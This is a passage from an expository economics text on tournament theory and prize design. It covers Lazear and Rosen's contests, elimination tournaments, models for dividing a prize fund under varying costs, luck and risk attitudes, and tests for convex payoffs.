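| 40 | 142 | 171 | 29 | Yes |
| 80 | 284 | 242 | −42 | Yes, if the loser can be made to pay |

When luck varies too little, the tournament breaks down because no pair of fixed efforts is stable. In this example, that happens when the standard deviation of luck is below about 29. With a standard deviation of 10, a worker who makes an effort of 100 nets 50 on average. If she makes none, she almost certainly loses but keeps the whole consolation prize of 82. Her opponent could then win 95% of the time with an effort of only about 24, which would give the first worker a reason to start working again. Lazear and Rosen write that contests are feasible only when chance is a significant factor.

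### The president's salary

Lazear and Rosen used the model to explain executive pay. A vice-president's salary may triple on the day he becomes president, although his skills can't have tripled overnight. If the salary is a prize, it motivates everyone below him who hopes to get the job, as it motivated him before his promotion, so it doesn't have to match what he contributes as president.

The two finalists for the presidency could be equally good, as in Southtown, and still end up with very different salaries. If part of what looks like luck is lasting ability that nobody could observe earlier, the winner will on average be the better of the two, but the difference in pay will still exaggerate the difference in ability.

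The theory is hard to test with salaries alone, because a market model in which the best manager gets the biggest job also predicts a large pay gap at the top. The two explanations differ on whether the president's work in his current job is worth his salary.

Piece rates are just as efficient in the simple model, so employers need another reason to hold a tournament. Lazear and Rosen suggest that it is often easier to tell which of two people did better than to measure how much each produced. Employers can count a salesman's sales and typically pay him by the piece, but an executive's effect on a company's profits is much harder to measure.

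Weaker workers can gain by entering tournaments designed for stronger ones. Suppose a weaker worker's effort costs twice as much as a stronger worker's, so that her efficient effort is 50. In a tournament designed for workers like her, she would net 25 on average. If she enters the stronger workers' tournament instead, her best effort level is about 17. She wins only 7% of the time but nets about 36 on average because the consolation prize is so large. Lazear and Rosen conclude that employers need to use credentials or past results to keep weaker workers out. With this sorting, pay differences between leagues partly reflect differences in quality, even though the winner's prize exaggerates quality differences within each league.

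### Where the expected payoff is convex

A competitor's prize jumps from W2 to W1 when they overtake their rival. But because luck also affects the result, the prize they can expect before the contest rises gradually with their lead in effort. In the example with σ = 40, the expected prize depends on that lead as follows.

| Effort compared with opponent's | Chance of winning | Expected prize | Gain from the last 50 units |
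|---|---|---|---|
| 100 behind | 4% | 35 | |
| 50 behind | 19% | 56 | 21 |
| Level | 50% | 100 | 44 |
| 50 ahead | 81% | 144 | 44 |
| 100 ahead | 96% | 165 | 21 |

The curve is S-shaped. It is convex while a contestant is behind, because each further unit of effort becomes more likely to decide the result as they catch up, and concave once they are ahead, because they gain less and less from extending the lead.

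By Jensen's inequality, a trailing contestant should seek risk and the leader should avoid it. If a contestant who is 50 behind doubles the standard deviation of her luck to 80, her chance of winning rises from 19% to 29%. If the leader does this instead, the leader's chance falls from 81% to 71%.

Contestants who are level have a different reason to like risk. Suppose both choose strategies that double the amount of luck in their results, while the prizes stay at 171 and 29. Effort now makes half as much difference to the chance of winning, so each cuts her effort from 100 to 50. Each still wins half the time, but her effort costs fall from 50 to 12.5. This explains the finding in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* that contestants choose more risk and less effort. *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025) adds that players who overestimate their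 own ability can choose less risk than rational ones, so the result depends on contestants judging their chances correctly.

The S-shape also depends on how effort turns into success. Lazear and Rosen add luck to effort, so the chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two efforts. Hirshleifer (1989) compares curves of this kind with the more usual assumption that success depends on the ratio of the efforts. In the simplest ratio version, a contestant's chance of winning is her share of the total effort. Against an opponent whose effort is 100, efforts of 50, 100, 150 and 200 win 33%, 50%, 60% and 67% of the time. That curve is concave everywhere, even for the contestant who is behind. Hirshleifer considers the S-shape consistent with military experience, but it might not apply to a piano competition.

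### One prize and many entrants

More entrants make the payoff more convex. Suppose ten people enter a contest with a single prize, and the best always wins. Someone of quality q wins if all nine others are worse. If F(q) is the share of people whose quality is below q, the chance of winning is F(q)⁹.

When quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, F(q) equals q. The chance of winning is 0.13 at quality 0.8 and 0.39 at 0.9, and it reaches 1 at the top of the scale. The judging involves no luck, and the curve is convex throughout because a contestant has to beat nine people at once. Contestants in the top tenth of the quality scale receive most of the expected reward.

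A normal distribution of quality gives a different result.

| Quality, in standard deviations above the mean | Chance of beating all nine | Gain from the last half unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| 2.5 | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The curve is convex only up to about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. More than 90% of entrants fall in that range, but the average winner, at about 1.5 standard deviations, is on the concave part. An entrant at 3 standard deviations gains almost nothing from being even better, because she would win anyway.

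With 100 entrants, the convex part extends to about 2.4 standard deviations, and with 1,000 to about 3.1. If quality has no upper limit, the convex part must end somewhere, because the chance of winning can't rise above 1. A fixed prize therefore can't reward exceptional quality without limit, whereas in Rosen's market the reward can keep growing because better singers get ever larger audiences.

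The even and normal cases can describe the same contest. If an organiser converts normally distributed scores into percentiles, the percentiles are spread evenly and the S-shaped curve becomes convex throughout, although nobody's chance of winning has changed. A claim of convexity therefore requires a cardinal scale of quality. Percentiles record only the order of the entrants and shrink the large gaps near the top.

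### Luck that everyone shares

Workers usually dislike risk, and a prize that depends partly on an opponent's luck is risky. Green and Stokey (1983), in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, studied when an employer should use such prizes anyway. In their model, a worker's output is a part that depends on her own effort and luck, plus a shock that affects every worker equally. For example, a local recession that head office can't observe might reduce the sales of every salesman in a region.

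The shared shock makes individual output a poor guide to effort, but it doesn't affect the ranking. If it takes 100 off everyone's sales, the salesmen stay in the same order. In the earlier example, individual luck has a standard deviation of 40. Adding a shared shock with a standard deviation of 100 raises the standard deviation of each worker's output from 40 to about 108. The standard deviation of the difference between two workers' outputs stays at about 57.

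Green and Stokey prove that individual contracts are better than a tournament when workers face no shared shock. For any tournament, an employer can calculate the average satisfaction a worker would get from each level of output, across all the ways her rivals might perform. He can then promise her, for each level of output, a fixed sum that gives her the same satisfaction. She has the same reason to work, but she no longer bears the risk of a rival's good luck, so he can pay her less on average.

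When the shared shock is large enough, the tournament is the better scheme, because it removes a large source of noise and adds only a small one. It also doesn't require the employer to know how large such shocks tend to be. Ignoring the margins between competitors wastes information, but this loss becomes negligible in a large group. Among thousands of salesmen, someone who ranks above 90% of the others must have done about as well as the 90th percentile, whatever happened to the region.

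In such a large group, the organiser can set the pay for each level of quality by choosing the prize for each rank. Green and Stokey use this fact to prove that tournaments can approximate individual contracts as closely as desired. The payoff can be linear, concave or convex, so paying by rank allows convexity but doesn't guarantee it in a large contest with many graded prizes.

### Why the final needs the largest spread

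Many contests take place in rounds. *Prizes and Incentives in Elimination Tournaments* (Rosen 1985, published in the *American Economic Review* in 1986) considered knockout contests, such as tennis championships, and careers in which only people who win one promotion can compete for the next.

In an elimination tournament, a player who wins an early match secures the next prize and the chance to compete for larger ones. No rounds follow the final, so the gap between first and second prize must provide all the incentive to win it.

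Suppose eight equally good players meet in a three-round knockout, and a player's chance of winning a match is her share of the two players' combined effort. Her stake is the difference in value between winning the match and losing it. If each unit of effort costs 1, both players make an effort equal to a quarter of the stake. Each wins half the time, so a player gains half the stake on average, minus the quarter she puts in as effort. Playing is therefore worth a quarter of the stake more than losing without any effort.

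Suppose instead that the winner gets 100, the runner-up 60, the losing semi-finalists 30 each and the first-round losers nothing. The stake in the final is 100 − 60 = 40, so reaching the final is worth 60 + 10 = 70. The stake in the semi-final is therefore 70 − 30 = 40, and reaching the semi-final is worth 30 + 10 = 40. The stake in the first round is 40 − 0 = 40. Because the stake is the same in every round, players try equally hard throughout, even though the spread is 30 in the earlier rounds and 40 in the final.

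The next table divides the same total fund, 220, in other ways.

| Prizes (winner, runner-up, semi-finalists, first-round losers) | Stake in first round | Stake in semi-final | Stake in final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal spreads: 94, 63, 31, 0 | 41 | 39 | 31 |
| Larger final spread: 100, 60, 30, 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Winner-take-all: 220, 0, 0, 0 | 14 | 55 | 220 |

If the prize rises by the same amount with each round, players try least in the final. If the winner gets all the prize money, players try very hard in the final and much less in the first round. The best way to divide the money depends on the organiser's aim.

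In Rosen's basic model, where players are equally able and risk-neutral, the spreads before the final are all equal, and the final spread never needs to be more than twice as large. Prizes at the 1984 Grand Slam tennis tournaments rose more steeply. The singles champion received 19.2% of the singles money, the runner-up 9.6%, each losing semi-finalist 4.8% and each losing quarter-finalist about 2.4%, so the spread roughly doubled with each of these rounds.

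Rosen's extensions can account for some of this. If players are risk-averse, someone who has already secured a large prize cares less about the next thousand dollars, so the spreads between prizes have to keep rising from round to round. The same is true if the later rounds are more demanding. But players who expect to tire will save energy in the early rounds, and to prevent this the organiser has to put more of the money there. The model therefore helps explain a large first prize, but you would need to know a good deal about the players to predict how large it should be.

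Elimination also means that the largest prize spread separates people of similar ability. This is consistent with Galton's finding that the gaps in ability are widest at the top, because he compared neighbours in the ranking. The top two of 100 people differ by 0.36 standard deviations on average, much more than two neighbours in the middle but much less than two people picked at random, who differ by 1.13.

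When players differ in ability, steep prizes can strengthen the link between quality and success. Rosen simulated a contest in which two strong players each met a weak one in the semi-final. If both tried equally hard, a strong player would beat a weak one two times in three. Strong players won 69% of the time when the final's prize spread equalled the semi-final's, and 76% when it was eight times as large. A place in the final is worth more to someone who is likely to win it, so the strong player tries harder to get there. In the final, both players have the same stake and try equally hard, so a strong player's chance against a weak one returns to two in three.

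## Prize-design models: when a single large prize works best

In Lazear and Rosen's tournament, competition between employers determines the total prize money. Many organisers instead have a fixed sum, like Galton's £100, and only have to decide how to divide it. Most of the theory assumes that they want to maximise the contestants' total effort. Whether a single first prize achieves this depends mainly on how the cost of effort rises and on what kind of luck affects the result.

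In the examples below, the prizes add up to 1 and the cost of effort is in the same units. Unless stated otherwise, contestants care only about their average reward.

### Three equal contestants and no luck

In an all-pay contest, contestants can't recover their effort, whether they win or lose. Suppose there are three equally able contestants, and whoever makes the most effort always comes first. The organiser can give the whole prize fund to the winner (1, 0, 0) or split it equally between the top two (½, ½, 0).

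In equilibrium, each contestant picks an effort at random from a range, because an opponent who expected a fixed effort could beat it by trying very slightly harder. Let q be the chance that a particular effort beats any one opponent. With a single prize, a contestant has to beat both opponents, so her expected prize is q². With two prizes, she only has to avoid coming last. She loses to both opponents with probability (1 − q)², so her expected prize is ½[1 − (1 − q)²], or q − q²/2.

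She is willing to choose at random only if every effort in the range leaves her equally well off on average. The lowest effort is zero, which wins nothing at no cost, so her average net reward is zero for every effort in the range. The average winnings from each effort therefore equal its cost. If an effort of x costs x, the efforts are as follows.

| Chance of beating one opponent | Effort with one prize | Effort with two equal prizes |
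|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The single prize makes low efforts lower and high efforts higher. But under either schedule, each contestant wins a third of the fund on average, and so spends a third on effort. If the cost of effort is linear, mean effort is therefore one third under both schedules.

With other costs, contestants still spend a third on average, but how much effort this buys depends on how widely their efforts vary.

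| Cost of an effort of x | Mean effort with one prize | Mean effort with two equal prizes |
|---|---|---|
| x² (convex) | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| x (linear) | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| √x (concave) | 0.20 | 0.13 |

If the cost of effort is convex, each additional unit of effort costs more than the last, so the wide spread of effort levels that a single prize creates is wasteful. If the cost is concave, the first units cost the most, so alternating between idleness and all-out effort costs less than always making a moderate effort.

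In *Turning Up the Heat*, Fang, Noe and Strack (2020) proved that when contestants are equally able, moving prize money from a lower rank to a higher one raises mean effort if the cost of effort is concave and lowers it if the cost is convex. Convex costs are the usual assumption, since the tenth hour of work in a day is more tiring than the first. With convex costs, the best schedule gives equal prizes to everyone except the person who comes last. Fang, Noe and Strack conclude that softer grading curves and less competitive promotion systems, which critics often attribute to laxity or cronyism, can both reduce inequality and increase output.

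They also found that adding contestants discourages effort when costs are convex. In the single-prize example with a cost of x², a fourth contestant would lower mean effort from 0.50 to 0.40. Total effort would still rise slightly, from 1.5 to 1.6, because one more person would be trying.

An organiser who cares only about the best entry might also disagree with the advice to share prizes. When effort x costs x², the highest of the three efforts averages 0.75 with one prize and 0.67 with two, although mean effort is lower with one prize.

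### Abilities that only the contestant knows

Moldovanu and Sela studied contests in which people differ in ability and each knows only their own. More able contestants try harder, and no one needs to choose their effort at random, because rivals can't predict it anyway.

Suppose three contestants each have a cost per unit of effort that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.5 (for the most able) and 1 (for the least able).

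| Cost of a unit of effort | Effort with one prize | Effort with two equal prizes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.55 | 0.61 |
| 0.625 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 0.875 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.45 | 0.39 |

Splitting the prize encourages contestants of average and low ability, who have a better chance of coming second than first, but it discourages the most able, because the prize they were likely to win is smaller and they have less need to try hard. In this example the second effect is larger, so a single prize is better. Moldovanu and Sela proved that a single prize is best for any distribution of abilities if the cost of effort is linear or concave.

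Olszewski and Siegel (2017), in *Performance-Maximizing Contests*, use contests with many entrants to give an intuition for why a single large prize can work best. Increasing a prize makes the people just below that rank compete harder for it, but everyone above that rank can ease off because they now have a better prize to fall back on. Nobody ranks above first place, so increasing the first prize only makes people compete harder.

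Convex costs can reverse the result because they hold back the most able contestants, who make the largest efforts. If each cost in the example rises with the square of effort, mean effort is 0.57 with one prize and 0.59 with two. Whether splitting the prize money is better depends on the number of contestants, the distribution of abilities and the shape of the cost function. Moldovanu and Sela also give an example in which several prizes remain better even when an entry fee keeps out the weakest contestants, so the benefit doesn't come only from encouraging people with little chance of winning.

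Even when a single prize is best, moving money from a lower middle prize to a higher one can reduce effort. Goel (2022) found this in *Optimal grading contests* for linear costs, with the effect depending on the distribution of abilities. This matters when the organiser can't make the first prize any larger, as with the top grade in a class. For some distributions, it is then best to spread the remaining money equally over all the middle ranks.

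### Luck that contestants can't control

In Lazear and Rosen's model, each contestant's output is effort plus luck. In *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails*, Drugov and Ryvkin (2018) asked how to divide a fixed prize fund in such a tournament. They assumed that contestants are equally able, that the cost of effort is convex and that luck varies enough for everyone to choose the same fixed effort.

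These assumptions differ from those of Fang, Noe and Strack only in adding luck, yet when the luck is normally distributed, a single prize is best. In the all-pay contest, a single prize spread efforts out, which was wasteful because effort costs were convex. Here everyone makes the same effort, so all that matters is how much a little extra effort raises a contestant's expected prize.

Whether a single large prize works best depends on the gaps between finishers and the cost of each incentive. Since efforts are equal, luck alone decides the order, and extra effort changes it only when two contestants are close together. To make fifth place worth £1 more than sixth, the organiser has to give an extra £1 to each of the top five, which costs £5. Spending that £5 on the first prize alone would make first place worth £5 more than second. Rewarding fifth place is therefore worthwhile only if a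 little extra effort raises the chance of reaching the top five by more than five times as much as it raises the chance of coming first.

Whether a single large prize works best depends on the failure rate of the distribution of luck, which is the density at a value divided by the chance of exceeding that value. If the failure rate rises with luck, as it does for a normal distribution, people with very good luck tend to be bunched fairly closely, and competition is fiercest for first place. If it falls, someone whose luck exceeds a high value has probably exceeded it by a lot, so the leader is so far ahead that a little more effort by the others is unlikely to change who wins.

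Drugov and Ryvkin show that a single prize is best when the distribution of luck has a rising failure rate, and that equal prizes for everyone but the last contestant are best when the failure rate is falling. The exponential distribution is the boundary case because its failure rate is constant. With exponential luck, the average gap between first and second is twice the gap between second and third, and three times the gap between third and fourth. Any division of the fund then produces the same effort, provided the last contestant gets nothing.

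The next table shows how much a small increase in effort adds to the expected prize, per unit of effort, in a ten-person contest. The scale of luck differs between rows, so useful comparisons are within each row.

| Distribution of luck | Failure rate | One prize | Nine equal prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Rises | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Exponential with mean 1 | Constant | 0.10 | 0.10 |
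| Pareto, where the chance of exceeding x is 1/x | Falls | 0.018 | 0.091 |

When luck follows a Pareto distribution, sharing the prize money makes the incentive five times as strong. If the cost of effort rises with its square, contestants will exert five times as much.

Many heavy-tailed distributions have a failure rate that rises and then falls, and for these the best number of equal prizes is often between one and the maximum. In one of Drugov and Ryvkin's examples with ten contestants, the chance of a very large value falls to about a quarter each time the value doubles, and the best number of prizes is four or five. If the chance falls to about an eighth instead, the best number is three. When the failure rate has this shape, larger contests need at least as many prizes as smaller ones. If the distribution of luck is symmetric, fewer than half the contestants should get a prize.

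This is nearly the opposite of Galton's rule, which gives a larger share to first prize when a heavier tail puts the winner further ahead. If the lead is due to luck, rewarding it does little to encourage effort. Drugov and Ryvkin suggest that prize sharing could therefore increase effort and reduce inequality in fields where success is heavy-tailed, such as creative work. But heavy-tailed success doesn't prove that luck is heavy-tailed. It could also come from differences in ability, and Drugov and Ryvkin assume that all contestants are equally able.

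When contestants differ in strength, the prizes also affect who tries hardest. *Player strength and effort in contests* finds that stronger players try harder than weaker ones when the winner takes everything, but less hard when everyone but the last-placed contestant gets a prize.

### Contestants who choose their own risk

In 1829 the Liverpool and Manchester Railway held the Rainhill Trials to find the best locomotive. The builders chose how much risk to take as well as how hard to work. *Cycloped*, powered by a horse, was fairly predictable. *Novelty*, the first tank locomotive, could have been extremely powerful or a spectacular failure. *Rocket*, which combined several recent innovations, won.

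In *Winning ways*, Fang, Ke and colleagues (2024) model contestants who choose only how much risk to take. Each contestant has a fixed average performance and can add any gamble that doesn't change the average or make performance negative. The table shows what three contestants with an average performance of 1 would do under different prizes.

| Prizes | Median performance | Highest possible performance | Standard deviation |
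|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 3 | 0.89 |
| ⅔, ⅓, 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.58 |
| ½, ½, 0 | 1.13 | 1.5 | 0.45 |

When the gaps between prizes grow towards first place, performance is positively skewed, with many poor results and a few excellent ones. When the gaps shrink, the skew is negative, and when they are equal, performance is spread evenly. Adding entrants has a similar effect to widening the gaps towards the top. If ten people with an average performance of 1 compete for a single prize, the highest possible performance is 10 but the median is about 0.02.

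Gambling also changes the shape of the payoff. If the expected prize were convex in performance over some range, contestants would gain by gambling over that range, by Jensen's inequality. As they all did so, high performances would become more common and less likely to win, until the convexity disappeared. In the top row of the table, a contestant who performs at 1 wins a third of the time, and one who performs at 2 wins two thirds of the time. The expected prize rises in a straight line up to the highest performance, so someone who measured rewards against performance would find no convexity, even though the winner takes everything.

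Earlier models usually let contestants choose only how widely their results varied, with good and bad luck equally likely. In those models, contestants typically take as much risk as possible if fewer than half of them can win, and no risk if more than half can. When contestants can also choose skewed gambles, they always take some risk, and the skew changes direction when the share who can win crosses one half.

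A prize for last place can also encourage gambling, because it reduces what contestants lose by failing. Contestants compete for what they can gain over last place. With prizes of 70, 30 and 0, those gains are 70 and 30, so first place accounts for 70% of the total. If the organiser moves 20 from first place to last, the prizes become 50, 30 and 20. The gains fall to 30 and 10, so first place now accounts for 75% of the total, even though the prizes are more equal. Fang, Ke and colleagues show that contestants then take more risk.

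Risk-taking makes it harder to identify talent. Suppose two candidates for promotion produce 2 and 1 on average. Without gambling, the better one always wins. If both can gamble freely, the better candidate's output is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 4. The weaker candidate produces nothing half the time and otherwise has the same spread of output as the better one, so she wins a quarter of the time. According to Fang, Ke and colleagues, earlier work by Fang and Noe found that less competitive promotion policies can improve selection by reducing this gambling.

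*Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2025) models contestants who choose both their effort and their risk. In this model, winner-take-all maximises effort whether costs are concave, convex or switch once between the two, because contestants use whichever way of varying their output is less costly.

Suppose someone wants her output to be 0 or 2 with equal probability. She can toss a coin to choose between an effort of 0 and an effort of 2, or she can always make an effort of 1 and take an even gamble that turns it into an output of 0 or 2. If an effort of x costs x², the coin toss costs 2 on average and the gamble costs 1. If it costs √x, the coin toss costs about 0.71 on average and the gamble still costs 1.

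When costs are convex, contestants make a fixed effort and gamble, which makes the effective cost of output a straight line. When costs are concave, they vary their effort and the effective cost is the original one. If the cost curve has both convex and concave parts, they gamble across the convex part, which replaces it with a straight line. The contest is therefore equivalent to an all-pay contest without gambling in which costs are concave or linear. Fang, Noe and Strack showed that making the prizes more unequal can't reduce effort in such a contest.

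But if costs are convex throughout, winner-take-all is only as good as any other schedule. In the three-person example with a cost of x², suppose everyone makes an effort of m. Gambling makes the expected prize rise in a straight line with effort, so one more unit of effort is worth 1/(3m). That unit costs 2m, so m is about 0.41 whether there is one prize or two. Without gambling, effort is 0.50 with one prize and 0.56 with two. Gambling therefore removes winner-take-all's disadvantage but reduces effort under both schedules.

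The highest of the three outputs still differs between the two schedules, averaging 0.73 with one prize and 0.55 with two. A single prize therefore suits an organiser who wants one excellent locomotive, while an organiser who dislikes unpredictable output might prefer to split the prize.

The tie also depends on risk-taking being free. If costs are convex and risk-taking itself has a small cost, equal prizes for all but the last are best again. If reducing risk costs money instead, as in a factory trying to avoid errors, a single prize is best. Kim and colleagues point out that one contest that draws more effort than winner-take-all would be enough to disprove their theory.

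### Contestants who dislike risk or disappointment

A risk-averse contestant gets less satisfaction from each further dollar, so a second prize of $50,000 may motivate her almost as much as a first prize of $100,000. This usually favours sharing the prize money among several contestants. Drugov and Ryvkin (2021), in *Optimal prizes in tournaments under nonseparable preferences*, show that if the value of money doesn't depend on how hard someone has worked, greater risk aversion either moves the best prize schedule towards sharing or leaves it unchanged.

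A single prize can be best even when contestants dislike risk. If luck is uniformly distributed, a little extra effort makes coming first more likely and coming last less likely, but doesn't change the chance of any place in between. A second prize therefore doesn't encourage effort, and a single prize is best however much contestants dislike risk. The economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan also found that a single prize is best for up to three risk-averse contestants when the distribution of luck is symmetric and has one peak.

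The general rule can fail if extra money is worth more to people who have worked harder. Prizes then make further effort less unpleasant, and it may be best to give a prize even to the person who comes last.

In large contests without luck, Olszewski and Siegel find that risk aversion and convex costs have similar effects. If contestants are risk-averse and have convex costs, the organiser should offer many prizes whose values decline gradually. If contestants like risk and have linear costs, the organiser should offer as many prizes of the largest permitted size as the budget allows. Olszewski and Siegel think that gradually declining awards could suit research grants in subjects such as economics, where projects can often go ahead without funding. In chemistry, a partial grant may be useless if the project needs an expensive instrument.

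Loss aversion is a different kind of caution, in which a disappointment hurts more than an equally large pleasant surprise pleases. *Robust prizes in all-pay contests with loss aversion* (Ryvkin and Wu, 2026) studies an organiser who knows only that costs are convex and wants to maximise effort in the worst case. The best schedule again gives equal prizes to everyone except the last-placed contestant.

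Loss aversion affects how much the last person should get. If b is the bottom prize, d is the extra amount that everyone else gets and P is the chance of getting it, a contestant values the prizes at

b + [P − θP(1 − P)]d

where θ measures loss aversion. With θ = 2 and a 30% chance, the part in brackets is −0.12, so she would rather have b for certain than b plus a chance of more. When θ is above 1, a teaching award could therefore put off lecturers who have little hope of winning, even if entering costs them no effort. If loss aversion is strong enough, the organiser does best to offer a consolation prize, but some people will still stay out. Getting everyone to enter would leave too little money to reward effort.

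### Standards, shortlists and rival contests

Organisers can make a prize conditional on a minimum performance. In 2006, for example, Netflix offered a prize for an algorithm that predicted film ratings at least 10% more accurately than its own. Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang (2024), in *Tournaments with a Standard*, found that when luck affects performance, the best standard is always at a peak of the distribution of performance. Extra effort makes a difference to someone who would otherwise fall just short, and more people are close to the standard if it is set where performances are most common.

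With normally distributed luck, the standard is then the average performance, so each contestant meets it half the time. In a contest with three people, all three miss it one time in eight, and nobody gets a prize. Nobody won the 142-mile race for driverless cars that the American defence research agency DARPA held in 2004, in which the best vehicle covered only 7.32 miles.

When the failure rate rises, a single prize is still best even if contestants must meet a standard to win it. When the failure rate falls, the organiser should divide the fund equally among all the places and pay one share to each contestant who meets the standard. Each contestant's pay then depends only on meeting the standard, so the tournament becomes a system of individual bonuses.

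Valvassori Bolgè (2026), in *Optimal Large-Contest Design*, reaches a similar result for a very large contest with a fixed number of equal prizes. Suppose there are enough prizes for a third of the contestants, each prize is worth 1, and an effort of x costs x². If the prizes go to the best performers, competition pushes the winners' effort up to 1, where its cost equals the value of the prize. The other two thirds make no effort, so mean effort is 0.33. If the prizes are instead drawn by lottery among everyone whose effort reaches 0.57, all contestants take part, because a one-in-three chance of winning is just enough to make that effort worthwhile. Mean effort is then 0.57.

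The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, has used such a lottery for one class of grants. Funders usually justify lotteries by saying that good proposals are hard to rank, but in Valvassori Bolgè's model a lottery increases effort when performance is easy to observe. When performance is noisier, awarding the prizes to the best performers works better.

Restricting entry can also reverse the case for a single prize. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction*, assume private abilities and linear costs, as in the simplest case of Moldovanu and Sela's model, but let the organiser observe entrants' abilities and admit only the best. Total effort is then highest with equal prizes for everyone on the shortlist except the person who comes last. The ideal length of the shortlist depends on the distribution of abilities,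 but in a very large contest it never exceeds about 32% of entrants. To get the highest possible effort from one person, the organiser should admit only the two ablest entrants and offer a single prize. These results require the organiser to rank the entrants correctly before they have done any work, which would be difficult for a jury.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Prize Design in Parallel Rank-order Contests*, studied contests that compete for entrants. Contestants have private abilities and linear costs, and each can enter only one contest. For a wide range of goals based on effort, each organiser does best with a single prize whatever the others offer, even though several prizes could attract more people. An organiser who instead wants to attract as many people as possible above some level of skill should offer several equal prizes.

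### The best schedule under each set of assumptions

The table gives the schedule that produces the most total effort. "Equal prizes for all but the last" means the person who comes last gets nothing.

| Model | Main assumptions | Best schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Fang, Noe and Strack | Equal abilities, no luck, concave cost | One prize |
| Fang, Noe and Strack | Equal abilities, no luck, convex cost | Equal prizes for all but the last |
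| Moldovanu and Sela | Private abilities, linear or concave cost | One prize |
| Moldovanu and Sela | Private abilities, convex cost | One prize or several, depending on the details |
| Drugov and Ryvkin | Equal abilities, luck with a rising failure rate | One prize |
| Drugov and Ryvkin | Equal abilities, luck with a falling failure rate | Equal prizes for all but the last |
| Kim and colleagues | Equal abilities, contestants choose their own risk | One prize, tied with the others if cost is convex throughout |
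| Olszewski and Siegel | Many contestants, risk aversion, convex cost | Many prizes that decline gradually |
| Ryvkin and Wu | Loss aversion, unknown convex cost | Equal prizes for all but the last, who gets a smaller prize if loss aversion is strong |
| Drugov and colleagues | Minimum standard, luck with a rising failure rate | One prize, if anyone qualifies |
| Drugov and colleagues | Minimum standard, luck with a falling failure rate | An equal share for everyone who qualifies |
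| Valvassori Bolgè | Very many contestants, fixed number of equal prizes, little noise | A lottery among those who reach a threshold |
| Liu and colleagues | Private abilities, linear cost, shortlist of the ablest | Equal prizes for all but the last on the shortlist |
| Deng and colleagues | Private abilities, linear cost, rival contests | One prize |

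## How to test whether a payoff is convex

A test of convexity has to start with the scale used to measure quality, because the same rewards can look convex, linear or concave on different scales.

### The scale problem

Four violinists have the earnings below, and three critics score them on different scales.

| Violinist | Earnings | First critic's score | Second critic's score | Third critic's score |
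|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 4 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Cara | 9 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Dev | 16 | 4 | 16 | 64 |

The three critics rank Ann, Ben, Cara and Dev in the same order, but the payoff has a different shape on each critic's scale. On the first critic's scale, the first extra point adds 3 to earnings, the next adds 5 and the last adds 7, so the payoff is convex. On the second critic's scale, every point adds 1, so the payoff is linear. On the third critic's scale, each point adds 0.43 between Ann and Ben, 0.26 between Ben and Cara, and 0.19 between Cara and Dev, so the payoff is concave.

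Any payoff that rises with quality becomes linear if we use the reward itself as the quality score. A claim of convexity is therefore meaningful only if there is a reason, independent of the rewards, to think that equal differences in score represent equal differences in quality. Percentiles and most marks out of ten do not meet this condition. For example, if a jury gives three pianists 9, 8 and 7, the marks show who played better but not whether the gaps in quality are equal.

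Rosen remarked in *The Economics of Superstars* that a cardinal measure of talent has to be based on actual outcomes. Examples include the number of patients a surgeon saves, the number of aircraft a fighter pilot shoots down and the percentage return on an investment.

Whether a payoff is convex can depend on the scale used to measure ability, and outcomes don't always show which scale to use. In chess, a player rated 200 points above her opponent can expect about 76% of the points from their games, whether they are masters or beginners, so a given difference in rating means the same thing at every level. But the same formula also gives each player a strength, which grows tenfold with every 400 rating points. Her expected share of the points from a game is her share of the two players' combined strength. Income proportional to strength would be a straight line on the strength scale but a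 convex curve on the rating scale, doubling every 120 points. Both scales give identical predictions, so game results can't show which is the right one.

Some findings don't depend on the scale used for quality. A sudden jump in reward is still a jump if the quality axis is smoothly stretched. Comparisons between two rewards don't depend on the scale either. If the violinists' fees were 1, 2, 3 and 4 and their press coverage was 1, 4, 9 and 16, coverage would be a convex function of fees on any quality scale.

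### The usual tests and what they assume

The most common test is to fit the regression w = a + bq + cq², where w is the payoff and q is quality. Researchers call the payoff convex if c is reliably above zero. This assumes that the payoff has the same curvature everywhere. If the true curve is concave at low quality and convex at high quality, c averages the two curvatures and can come out positive.

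The squared term is even less reliable as evidence that a curve falls and then rises. In simulations on the statistics blog Data Colada, fitting a parabola produced U-shapes in a very large share of data sets that had none, because a parabola fitted to a curve that bends without changing direction often has its turning point inside the data. Even when a positive c correctly indicates the bend, the fitted parabola can misrepresent nearly everything else about the curve.

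A second test is to regress the logarithm of reward on the logarithm of quality and check whether the slope is above one. This slope is the elasticity of reward with respect to quality, so it is a reliable test of convexity only if the payoff is a pure power of quality. The test would wrongly classify the payoff of the singer who pays for her hall as convex, and it would miss the convexity of 10 + q² at low quality.

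The log-log test also needs a quality scale with a true zero. If an examination is marked from 200 to 800 and the reward doubles between scores of 400 and 600, the log-log slope is 1.71. After subtracting the 200-point minimum from each score, the slope is exactly 1. The test also excludes people who earned nothing, because zero has no logarithm, and in a winner-take-all contest nearly everyone earns nothing.

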